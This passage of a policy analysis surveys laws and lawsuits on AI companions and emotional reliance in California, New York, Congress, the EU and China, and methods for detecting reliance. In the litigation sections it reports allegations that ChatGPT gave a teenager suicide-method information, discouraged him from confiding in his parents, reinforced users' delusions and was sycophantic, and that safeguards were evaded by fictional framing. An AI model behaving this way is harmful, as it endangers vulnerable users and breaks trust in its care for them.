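Even a companion app might fall outside a definition that requires unprompted emotional questions. Bennett's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the California Assembly, describes chatbots that send messages such as "I miss you" to people who have stopped using them. These messages are unprompted and emotional, but they aren't questions.

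A newer New York bill, S9051B, would turn this part of the definition into a prohibition. It would forbid AI companions from asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions and from engaging in "flattery or sycophancy" with them, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes the bill as applying to companions that give ongoing, adaptive responses. That test is much broader, so a company couldn't avoid it just by keeping its chatbot from asking questions. By August 2026, both houses had passed the bill, but Gluck and Fryc's tracker did not yet list it as signed.

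### California's change of view

California's definition of a companion chatbot has stayed the same since 2025, but legislative staff now describe its scope differently. In September 2025 Bennett contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with platforms such as Replika, which their makers explicitly market as companions. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated in *SB 1119* (2026), its analysis of a new bill on children and chatbots, that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots".

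The committee's staff pointed out that these assistants often write in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats, and that they can be highly sycophantic. The staff also noted that Altman had promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend".

The incidents legislators were hearing about had probably also changed their minds. The July analysis lists eight cases in which people have alleged that a chatbot contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. Six of them involve ChatGPT, so a law that covered only companion products would have missed most of the cases. This doesn't show that ChatGPT is riskier than a companion product, since far more people use it.

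Industry groups had read the definition broadly from the start. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected in 2025 that SB 243 still covered general-purpose models. It asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting "a user's social needs", and whether one that draws on earlier queries can sustain a relationship. By 2026 TechNet stated as fact that the definition covers general-purpose systems, and argued that the new rules should therefore suit them.

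A court doesn't have to follow either view. A 2026 staff analysis is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2025, but it is stronger evidence of what they meant in SB 1119, which they passed after staff had described the definition this way. A TechNet member would still find it awkward to argue that its assistant was never a companion chatbot.

### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

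Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared this could amount to a total ban. OpenAI and the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then jointly proposed a ballot measure but halted it after child safety groups and others objected. SB 1119 builds on that proposal.

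GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the bill's final text, which takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243 but protects only people under 18. The bill exempts universities and colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively for education, and organisations that offer one exclusively to their staff for work. The workplace exemption depends on who is offered the chatbot and for what setting, so it avoids the difficulty with SB 243's phrase "used only for".

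A company must either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal that parents set up on a device, or treat them all as children. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and document what it has done to reduce them. A company that lets children use its chatbot must also have a plan for responding to suicidal users and tell children periodically that they are talking to an AI.

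The default settings for children must limit features that can strengthen attachment. The chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and children can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so a 17-year-old whose parent hasn't linked an account can't use the chatbot for more than two hours a day, even for homework.

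Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, or claiming to understand the child because of their special relationship. They must do the same to prevent it from discouraging breaks, discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult, or encouraging "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support".

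Comforting an upset teenager seems to be allowed, since comfort alone doesn't encourage reliance. Telling the teenager "You can always come to me instead of your mum" would clearly be a problem. "I'm here whenever you need me" is harder to classify, and an assistant might say it simply because it sounds kind.

### From sycophancy to flattery

The June version of SB 1119 would have defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. It would have prohibited chatbots from being "excessively sycophantic", meaning sycophantic enough to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the definition was subjective and hard to apply. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, thought it might violate the First Amendment, which protects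 free speech.

The final law requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and doesn't use the word "sycophantic". This wording is easier to check because an auditor can compare the praise in a reply with the work or conduct it refers to, without proving that the reply increased engagement or impaired anyone's choices.

The law's limit on praise restricts the most obvious form of sycophancy but may leave more harmful forms alone. Suppose a teenager describes a quarrel with her father, and the chatbot, without praising her, agrees that he was unfair. This kind of support made people less willing to apologise in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but it may not count as praise or flattery. A limit on praise also wouldn't stop a chatbot from choosing evidence to suit the user's guess, as in Batista and Griffiths' number game.

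### Dates, penalties and adults

The duties begin in stages.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, limits on chatbot behaviour, and rules on advertising and children's data begin |
| January 1, 2028 | The attorney general must have a public system for complaints, and companies must have tested whether children and parents can find the safety features |
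| January 1, 2029 | Independent audits are due for chatbots already available |
| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption ends for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue |

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, though emotional harm has to amount to serious emotional distress.

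SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. SB 1119 sets no separate date for the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. The old rules therefore appear to end six months before most of the new ones begin.

Adults gain very little from SB 1119 unless a company chooses to treat everyone as a child. SB 243 does cover adults, but it requires a company to disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled, and most people who become attached to ChatGPT know it is artificial. Beyond that, adults mainly get a protocol for conversations about suicide and the right to sue over violations. Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot matters less than one might expect for someone like DiNello, because California's law doesn't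 address reliance in adults.

### The dispute over exemptions

Companies have good reasons to want narrower definitions. TechNet argued in 2025 that general-purpose models are much less likely than realistic characters to deceive people, so regular reminders would add cost without much benefit. In 2026 it objected to putting the same time limits on companion products and on a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school. It also pointed out that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it was working.

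The objection about schoolwork seems strong, since spending two hours on an essay is quite different from spending them with a simulated boyfriend. The argument about deception is weaker. People can become attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a person, so a low risk of confusion doesn't imply a low risk of reliance.

Some proposed exemptions are harder to justify on safety grounds. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in March 2026 and found that they closely resembled a new Oregon law. But every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded popular chatbots from companies such as Meta and Google. A company might then have legal duties for a model in its own app but none for the same model inside a social network, where a lonely person could confide in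 it just as easily.

The six bills also limited who could sue, and some allowed only the state's attorney general to do so. Their rules for children applied only under certain conditions. Hawaii's bill, for example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Critics called such wording a loophole, but the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, worried that Hawaii's wording could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users.

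Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. An advocate at the Tech Oversight Project accused technology lobbyists of supplying whole bills to legislators. A Chamber of Progress official had not seen a model bill but described Google as "consistent on what they want to see". The bills' similar wording suggests some coordination, though it doesn't show who wrote the exemptions.

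Governors later signed the bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Georgia and Idaho, and Arizona's governor vetoed the one there, according to Gluck and Fryc. Nebraska's original bill stalled, and the state enacted LB 525 instead. Legislators could still amend the bills after March, so the exemptions that Transformer described may not be in the final laws.

### Bills in Congress

The definition matters more in the GUARD Act than in any of these state laws, because the bill would ban minors from AI companions altogether. A company would have to freeze existing accounts until it had verified that their owners were adults. Violations would carry penalties of up to $250,000 each. The original bill required age checks for every AI chatbot, but the amended version requires them only for companions. A company whose chatbot falls outside the definition would therefore avoid both the checks and the ban.

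EFF predicted that the original definition would "easily sweep in general-purpose tools like ChatGPT". It considers the new one narrower but still unclear. An assistant that discusses a teenager's breakup arguably engages in an interaction involving emotional disclosures. If that made the whole product a companion, its provider would have to exclude teenagers or give them a version that avoids such conversations. EFF expects high penalties and vague standards to push smaller developers towards blocking young users entirely.

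Other federal bills would let children keep using chatbots, with restrictions. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require "family accounts" through which parents control their children's use (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

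The House passed a package of online safety measures in late June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four competing bills, some of them about chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation as part of the annual defence policy bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

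Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state laws. Preemption would give companies one definition to follow instead of a different one in each state. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) criticises the GUARD Act for leaving differing state laws in place. The bill would preserve any state law that protects users at least as well as it does, so California could keep SB 1119 if its rules met that standard.

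Child safety groups fear that preemption would replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that passing something "mediocre or weak" and then overriding the states would be "a nonstarter".

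## Intended purpose and foreseeable use in Europe, China and the courts

Some of the American definitions depend on what a company designed its chatbot to do. European and Chinese regulators, and American judges, also have to decide how much a company's intentions matter when people use its product for something else.

A product's intended purpose is the use its maker designs and sells it for. Foreseeable use also includes any other use the maker could reasonably expect. A kitchen chair is intended for sitting, but its maker can expect people to stand on it to change a light bulb. A safety rule for products intended for climbing would cover ladders but not chairs. A rule based on foreseeable use would require the chair to hold a standing adult, but not a car, because its maker couldn't reasonably expect anyone to prop up a car with it.

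The uses a company can foresee also change as it learns about its customers. OpenAI might not have expected people to confide in ChatGPT in 2022, but it would be hard for the company to call that use unforeseeable after March 2025, when it published a study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, as specified in its instructions, promotional material, sales statements and technical documents. A company therefore can't rely on the small print to limit a system's intended purpose if its advertising suggests another use. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Such misuse can be ordinary and blameless, like standing on a chair.

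Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system is "high-risk" depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing, and sets strict requirements for most systems intended for them. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, has to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse by recruiters. Companionship isn't on the list, so this part of the Act doesn't require the maker of a general-purpose assistant to consider what happens to lonely users.

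A business that repurposes a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, but a person who uses the same assistant as a confidant does not change its legal category.

Some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If the new category depended on intended purpose, as most existing high-risk categories do, it would cover Replika but perhaps not ChatGPT.

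The Act also has stricter rules for systems that recognise emotions, but its definition covers only those that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. The definition excludes a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words.

The Act defines general-purpose models by capability instead of purpose, so it covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company sells them. Providers must document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole.

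Widespread emotional dependence could arguably be such a risk, but the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, singles out four others: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here mainly means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A company could follow the code closely and still pay little attention to whether individual users become too attached to its assistant.

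### When the ban on manipulation could apply

Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain manipulative systems, whatever their intended purpose. The main provision is violated only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of seriously impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must also lead the person to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

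An assistant that comforts someone every night wouldn't meet this test, even if she came to rely on it. The case would be much stronger if the assistant told her it would suffer whenever she talked to anyone else, and she stopped seeing her therapist as a result. The claim about suffering would be deceptive, and losing treatment could seriously harm her.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, state that the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because these earn it better human feedback. Preference training can produce sycophancy in a similar way, although agreeing with a user isn't always manipulative.

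A second provision bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with a requirement of significant harm. It could protect a teenager, or an adult whose depression amounts to a disability. Loneliness alone is less certain to qualify. The maximum fine for either violation is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most users will probably notice the EU AI Act mainly through its requirement that they be told they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Regulators can also use other laws. Duan and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority fined Replika €5 million.

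### What medical-device law does with a maker's claims

Medical-device law relies even more on what the maker intends. In the EU, a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, as shown by the label, instructions, advertising and clinical documents. The Court of Justice of the EU applied this rule strictly in 2012. BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain, and its competitor Brain Products argued that the system needed certification as a medical device. The court held that a product for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use, even though hospitals use very similar equipment for diagnosis.

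American law also classifies a product by what it is "intended" to do, but regulators may look beyond the label to the maker's statements and the circumstances of the sale. Under both systems, a chatbot would probably be a medical device if its maker advertised it as a treatment for depression, but probably not if the maker advertised it as a helpful assistant, even if thousands of depressed people talked to it every night.

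Regulating a product by the purpose its manufacturer states lets manufacturers know which rules apply before they start selling. It also stops regulators from treating a notebook as a medical device because someone keeps a mood diary in it. But it gives companies a reason to avoid describing benefits that their users already seek. A company that studied whether its assistant relieved depression and advertised the results could face more regulation than a competitor that did no such study.

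### China's definition

China's rules depend more on what happens between the user and the chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a law firm's full Japanese translation of the official text.

Article 2 covers AI services for the public in mainland China that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction", including emotional care, companionship and support. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, describes the exclusion more simply, as covering "task-oriented AI applications". Without the condition in the official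 text, a company could avoid the rules by calling its chatbot a work assistant.

The first draft, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), was broader than the final version. It covered emotional interaction by humanlike services even if it was not sustained, and its definition listed no exclusions. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could place significant new burdens on the makers of companions and chatbots. Duan and colleagues consider persistence the key to the final version, which focuses on long-term emotional company and does not cover a single conversation with a customer-service bot.

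### China's duties on dependence

Providers must not cater to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. This comes close to a ban on harmful sycophancy. Providers also must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Other duties apply in particular situations:

| Situation | What the provider must do |
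|---|---|
| Any use | Make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and let them leave easily |
| Every two hours of continuous use | Remind the user how long they have been using it |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user prominently, for example in a pop-up, that an AI generates the content |
| Extreme emotional swings | Respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
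| Clear danger to life, or a major financial loss | Intervene, and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| A user under 18 | Offer no virtual partners or relatives, and switch to a mode with features such as time limits |
| Ending the service | Tell users in advance if possible |

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but the official text requires it for all users. The rules don't define excessive dependence, so providers have to decide what counts as a sign of it.

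Duan and colleagues expect people to be much less likely to become dependent if they clearly know they are talking to a machine. That seems doubtful, since many people who become attached to ChatGPT already know it is a machine. A pop-up after two hours might still help by interrupting the conversation.

The duty to give advance notice applies when a provider ends a service. It might not have helped users who lost GPT-4o with a few hours' warning in August 2025, because OpenAI could have argued that it was only replacing a model within a service.

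The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. For a large company, the authorities' power to suspend new registrations or shut down the service is a greater threat.

### Whether China's rules cover a general-purpose assistant

As worded, the rules can cover general-purpose assistants. An assistant that remembers a user's troubles and comforts her night after night is providing something very like sustained emotional interaction, and the exclusion for work assistants no longer exempts it. An assistant that only a company's own staff can use is probably outside the rules, because the company doesn't offer it to the public.

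The uncertainty is mostly about "emotional interaction". Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, call the term highly abstract and vague. They worry that regulators could extend it to low-risk services such as teaching software, and suggest looking at four features:

- whether the exchange continues over time
- whether the system adapts to a particular user
- whether its replies go beyond the task into comfort or company
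- whether the service mainly exists for something other than completing tasks

A general-purpose assistant with memory can easily have the first three. But Dong and Wang would also rewrite Article 2 to cover services whose "main function or feature" is to build, maintain or strengthen a lasting emotional relationship. This would make the rules more predictable but exclude most general-purpose assistants, including those that some users rely on.

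The companies' behaviour suggests how they understand the rules. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba told users in early July that they would shut down the customised characters in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's largest general-purpose assistants. Users had been able to turn either assistant into a named tutor, role-playing character or companion with a fixed manner. According to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app.

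ByteDance may have moved the characters elsewhere to keep its main assistant outside the rules. That would again sort products by label, since an assistant without a custom character can still comfort people every night. But Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought the companies might also be cutting investment in a feature that made little money.

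The removal was also a blunt way to reduce dependence, because it ended other uses too. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) reports that people had used the characters to learn languages and write scenes as well as for company. Some users objected, as GPT-4o's users had, because they were losing a long-term companion.

### Foreseeable use in American courts

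American product-liability law has long held companies responsible for some uses they didn't intend. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver sued after his car's steering column struck his head in a collision. General Motors argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. A federal appeals court ruled that collisions were foreseeable, so the company had to take reasonable care to design a car that didn't make the injuries worse.

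California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger.

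These tests are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a physical product such as a chair. A court has to decide whether software is a product, and whether a complaint about a chatbot's words is a complaint about speech, which the First Amendment protects.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early federal case in Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Duan and colleagues explain that the court didn't accept at that stage that a language model's output was automatically protected speech. It was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

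The ruling decided only that the claims could go ahead. The parties later settled, so no jury determined whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. The decision also doesn't bind courts in California, and Character.AI is a companion product, not a general-purpose assistant.

Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users, is harder to classify as design or expression than a missing age check, which is clearly part of an app's design. Sycophancy also results from how the company trained the model, but it appears only in what the model writes.

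### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco state court on August 26, 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims include negligence, defective design and wrongful death. The case is the best-known test of whether the maker of a general-purpose assistant is responsible when a user starts confiding in it.

According to the complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. His parents allege that it later gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him several times from talking to them, and told him that it understood him in a way his family didn't. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm, but the company did nothing. The complaint includes his chat logs, but a court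 still has to decide what they prove.

Some of the allegations concern design choices that apply to every user. The Raines argue that humanlike language and false empathy made people emotionally attached to ChatGPT. They also accuse OpenAI of removing a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, and of shortening safety tests to release GPT-4o sooner.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 response, it argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had found information about suicide elsewhere. It said that he got around the safeguards by pretending to be writing about a character, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources or people he trusted. It also argued that he broke its terms of service, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

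OpenAI's argument about its terms of service seems weak. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had built a system to detect messages about self-harm, so it evidently expected some users to send them. Its arguments about causation are stronger, because the Raines have to show that ChatGPT's design contributed substantially to a death that may have had several causes.

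The referrals to crisis resources support both sides to some extent. They show that ChatGPT often pointed Adam towards help, but also that it repeatedly detected the danger and the conversations continued.

The case is still under way, and no court has found that ChatGPT was defective or that it caused Adam's death. OpenAI has changed some of its safeguards since the suit, but those changes don't by themselves prove that the earlier design was defective.

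### Later suits against OpenAI

Other families and users have since sued OpenAI. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In July a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). He blames a lack of safeguards, so the parties are likely to dispute whether OpenAI should have expected people to share their delusions with ChatGPT.

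*Lyons v. OpenAI*, which began in a federal court in California in December 2025, concerns a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. Dong and Wang treat the case as a clear example of the risks of chatbots agreeing too much with users, and blame companies for shortening safety tests. They may be right, but so far the case is evidence only of what the plaintiffs allege.

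A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This argument is stronger here than it would be in Raine, because a company can foresee that some of its hundreds of millions of users will be suicidal without being able to foresee that a particular user will shoot strangers.

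In none of these cases has a court found OpenAI liable.

### Whether companies never designed assistants as companions

Companies don't sell general-purpose AI assistants mainly for companionship, but their own statements and choices cast some doubt on the claim that the assistants were never designed as companions. People who want the law to look beyond product labels often start from that claim, and companies have an interest in it because it makes emotional reliance look accidental.

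On May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI presented GPT-4o and its expressive new voice, Altman posted the word "her" on X. In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with an AI operating system that starts out sorting his email. Altman may only have meant that people could now talk to a computer naturally, since he had praised the film in 2023 for predicting how people would interact with AI. Still, the comparison suggests that OpenAI had considered the possibility that users would become attached.

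Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI in the film, said Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT because he thought people would find her voice comforting. She declined, and later objected that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. OpenAI replied that the voice belonged to another actor and that it had never intended a resemblance. Even if that is correct, Johansson's account suggests that Altman wanted ChatGPT to sound comforting, though this isn't the same as wanting people to depend on it.

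OpenAI has also tried to set limits. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm and helpful by default without seeking emotional bonds with users. That August, when an interviewer asked Altman for an example of a decision that was good for the world but not for winning, he said OpenAI hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT.

Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, as part of treating "adult users like adults". He also said ChatGPT should be able to act like a friend for users who wanted that. OpenAI postponed the adult mode and eventually dropped it before release. Erotica isn't necessarily companionship, since some people would have used the feature only to write stories. But the plan shows that in late 2025 OpenAI was willing to deliberately extend ChatGPT into intimate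 use, and dropping it is equally good evidence that the company changed its mind.

Anthropic said in its 2025 study of emotional use that it hadn't designed Claude for emotional support. A year earlier, it had described training Claude to want a warm relationship with people, but to make clear that it couldn't form deep or lasting feelings for them. Anthropic therefore made Claude warm on purpose and tried to prevent some of the attachment that might result.

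Microsoft introduced a new version of Copilot in October 2024 as "an AI companion for everyone". Microsoft may have meant little more than a helpful presence, but a court or regulator could take the word "companion" literally. In July 2025 xAI went much further and added animated companions to Grok, including a flirtatious character called Ani. Grok is therefore a general-purpose assistant intended at least partly for companionship.

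Under the EU's definition of intended purpose, a chief executive's launch-day post could count as a promotional statement, but one word about a film would be weak evidence for classifying ChatGPT as a companion. A promise that it can act like a friend is more specific, and a company that made one would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen people using the product that way.

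## How a provider can detect reliance and respond

Even if a company can foresee that some people will rely emotionally on its assistant, it still has to identify them. It can look at what, when and how much people write, but it can't see what they do after closing the app.

### Signals and their other explanations

*From Reliance to Overreliance* lists 14 user behaviours that may point to a problem, including seeking comfort from a chatbot, letting it judge whether their feelings are justified, and treating it as the only one who can meet their needs. Five coders looked for these behaviours in 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers had already removed histories that were purely role-play.

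At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and more than half of the histories showed someone treating the chatbot as a real companion. Only 10.5% contained visible harm connected with the chatbot, such as distress. A provider that intervened at the first sign of any of these behaviours would therefore mostly interrupt people who showed no harm, though some harm may never appear in a chat.

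These rates are presumably lower for a general-purpose assistant. But The New York Times reported that conversations among ChatGPT's heaviest users sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness.

Every signal also has innocent explanations:

| Signal | How it might reflect reliance | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as pet names | The user treats the assistant as a partner | The user is joking or writing a story |
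| Frequency | The user turns to it whenever something goes wrong | The user needs it for work |
| Session length | The user finds it hard to stop | The user has a long essay to finish |
| Time of day | The user can't settle at night without it | The user works night shifts |
| Statements about other people | The user cancels plans in order to chat | The user is avoiding a friend who treats them badly |

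A provider can record when and for how long someone uses an assistant without reading their messages, but these signals are weak on their own, because a programmer and a lonely person may both spend three hours a night with ChatGPT. Long nightly sessions combined with messages about loneliness and cancelled plans would be much more informative.

### One message, one conversation or several weeks

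Suppose a woman writes, "You're the only one I can talk to about this." On its own, the message might mean that she is planning a surprise party. The rest of the conversation might show that she has had a miscarriage and hasn't told her family. She needs kindness, but she still may not be relying on the assistant. Reliance would become clearer over several weeks, if she came back every night and began turning down her sister's invitations so she could chat with it.

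The study of the 14 behaviours tested whether three open language models could detect them in single messages. The models also received up to five messages before and after each one as context. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one version of the detector met the study's standard.

The detectors missed every example of the other two, which were saying that one doesn't need to talk to other people and compulsively returning to the chatbot. These two are probably the closest of the 14 to emotional reliance. They were also the rarest, with five examples of the first and one of the second, which is too few to tell much about how detectable they are. Compulsive return would be easier to find in a record of visits than in the text of a message.

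Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million whole conversations with Claude and found that users initially approved of some harmful exchanges. A small model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including attachment and dependency. Habitually checking the assistant counted as mild dependency, distress when it was unavailable as moderate, and being unable to get through the day without it as severe.

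More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a mild case rated as moderate counts as a success. For privacy reasons, the researchers looked only at single conversations, so they couldn't check whether someone who said they needed Claude every day used it every day.

OpenAI has begun to carry safety information from one conversation to later ones, though not to detect emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A specially trained model writes the notes, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of risks spread across several conversations, the rate of safe responses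 rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company doesn't give the rates before and after, so it is hard to tell how many unsafe responses remain.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations. Reliance often involves no single alarming message, so a similar system for detecting it would have to record far more ordinary conversation, which would make the privacy problem worse.

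It would also be hard to check whether such a system was right. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing measures of AI dependence didn't match participants' own reports of being dependent.

### What a second flag adds

In the earlier example, 0.15% of users were emotionally reliant. A classifier flagged 90% of them (its sensitivity) and did not flag 99% of other users (its specificity), but only about 12% of the people it flagged were reliant. Among 800 million weekly users, this classifier would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million.

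A second flag can make it much more likely that a flagged user is reliant. Before any flag, the odds that a user is reliant are about 1 to 666. A reliant user is 90 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged (90% against 1%), so one flag raises the odds to about 1 to 7.4, a probability of 12%. If a second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, another flag multiplies the odds by 90 again, to about 12 to 1, or 92%. However, requiring both flags catches only 81% of reliant users instead of 90%.

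In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The classifier may flag a novelist whose narrator is lonely this week and again next week for the same reason. The table shows what happens among 100,000 users, 150 of them reliant, if the second check flags 90% of the reliant users the first one caught.

| Chance that a wrongly flagged user gets a second flag | Reliant users with two flags | Other users with two flags | Share who are reliant |
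|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 122 | 10 | 92% |
| 10% | 122 | 100 | 55% |
| 50% | 122 | 499 | 20% |
| 90% | 122 | 899 | 12% |

In the last row, the second flag adds nothing, because the novelist is as likely to get one as someone who is reliant. Running the same classifier on another message may therefore help very little. A different kind of evidence, such as a change in the user's hours or the user's own answer to a question, is more likely to correct the first mistake.

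Frequent checks also wrongly flag more people over time. If a weekly check wrongly flagged 1% of users who weren't reliant, and its mistakes were independent from week to week, about 41% of those users would be flagged at least once within a year. A provider should therefore look for repeated flags within a short period and let old ones expire.

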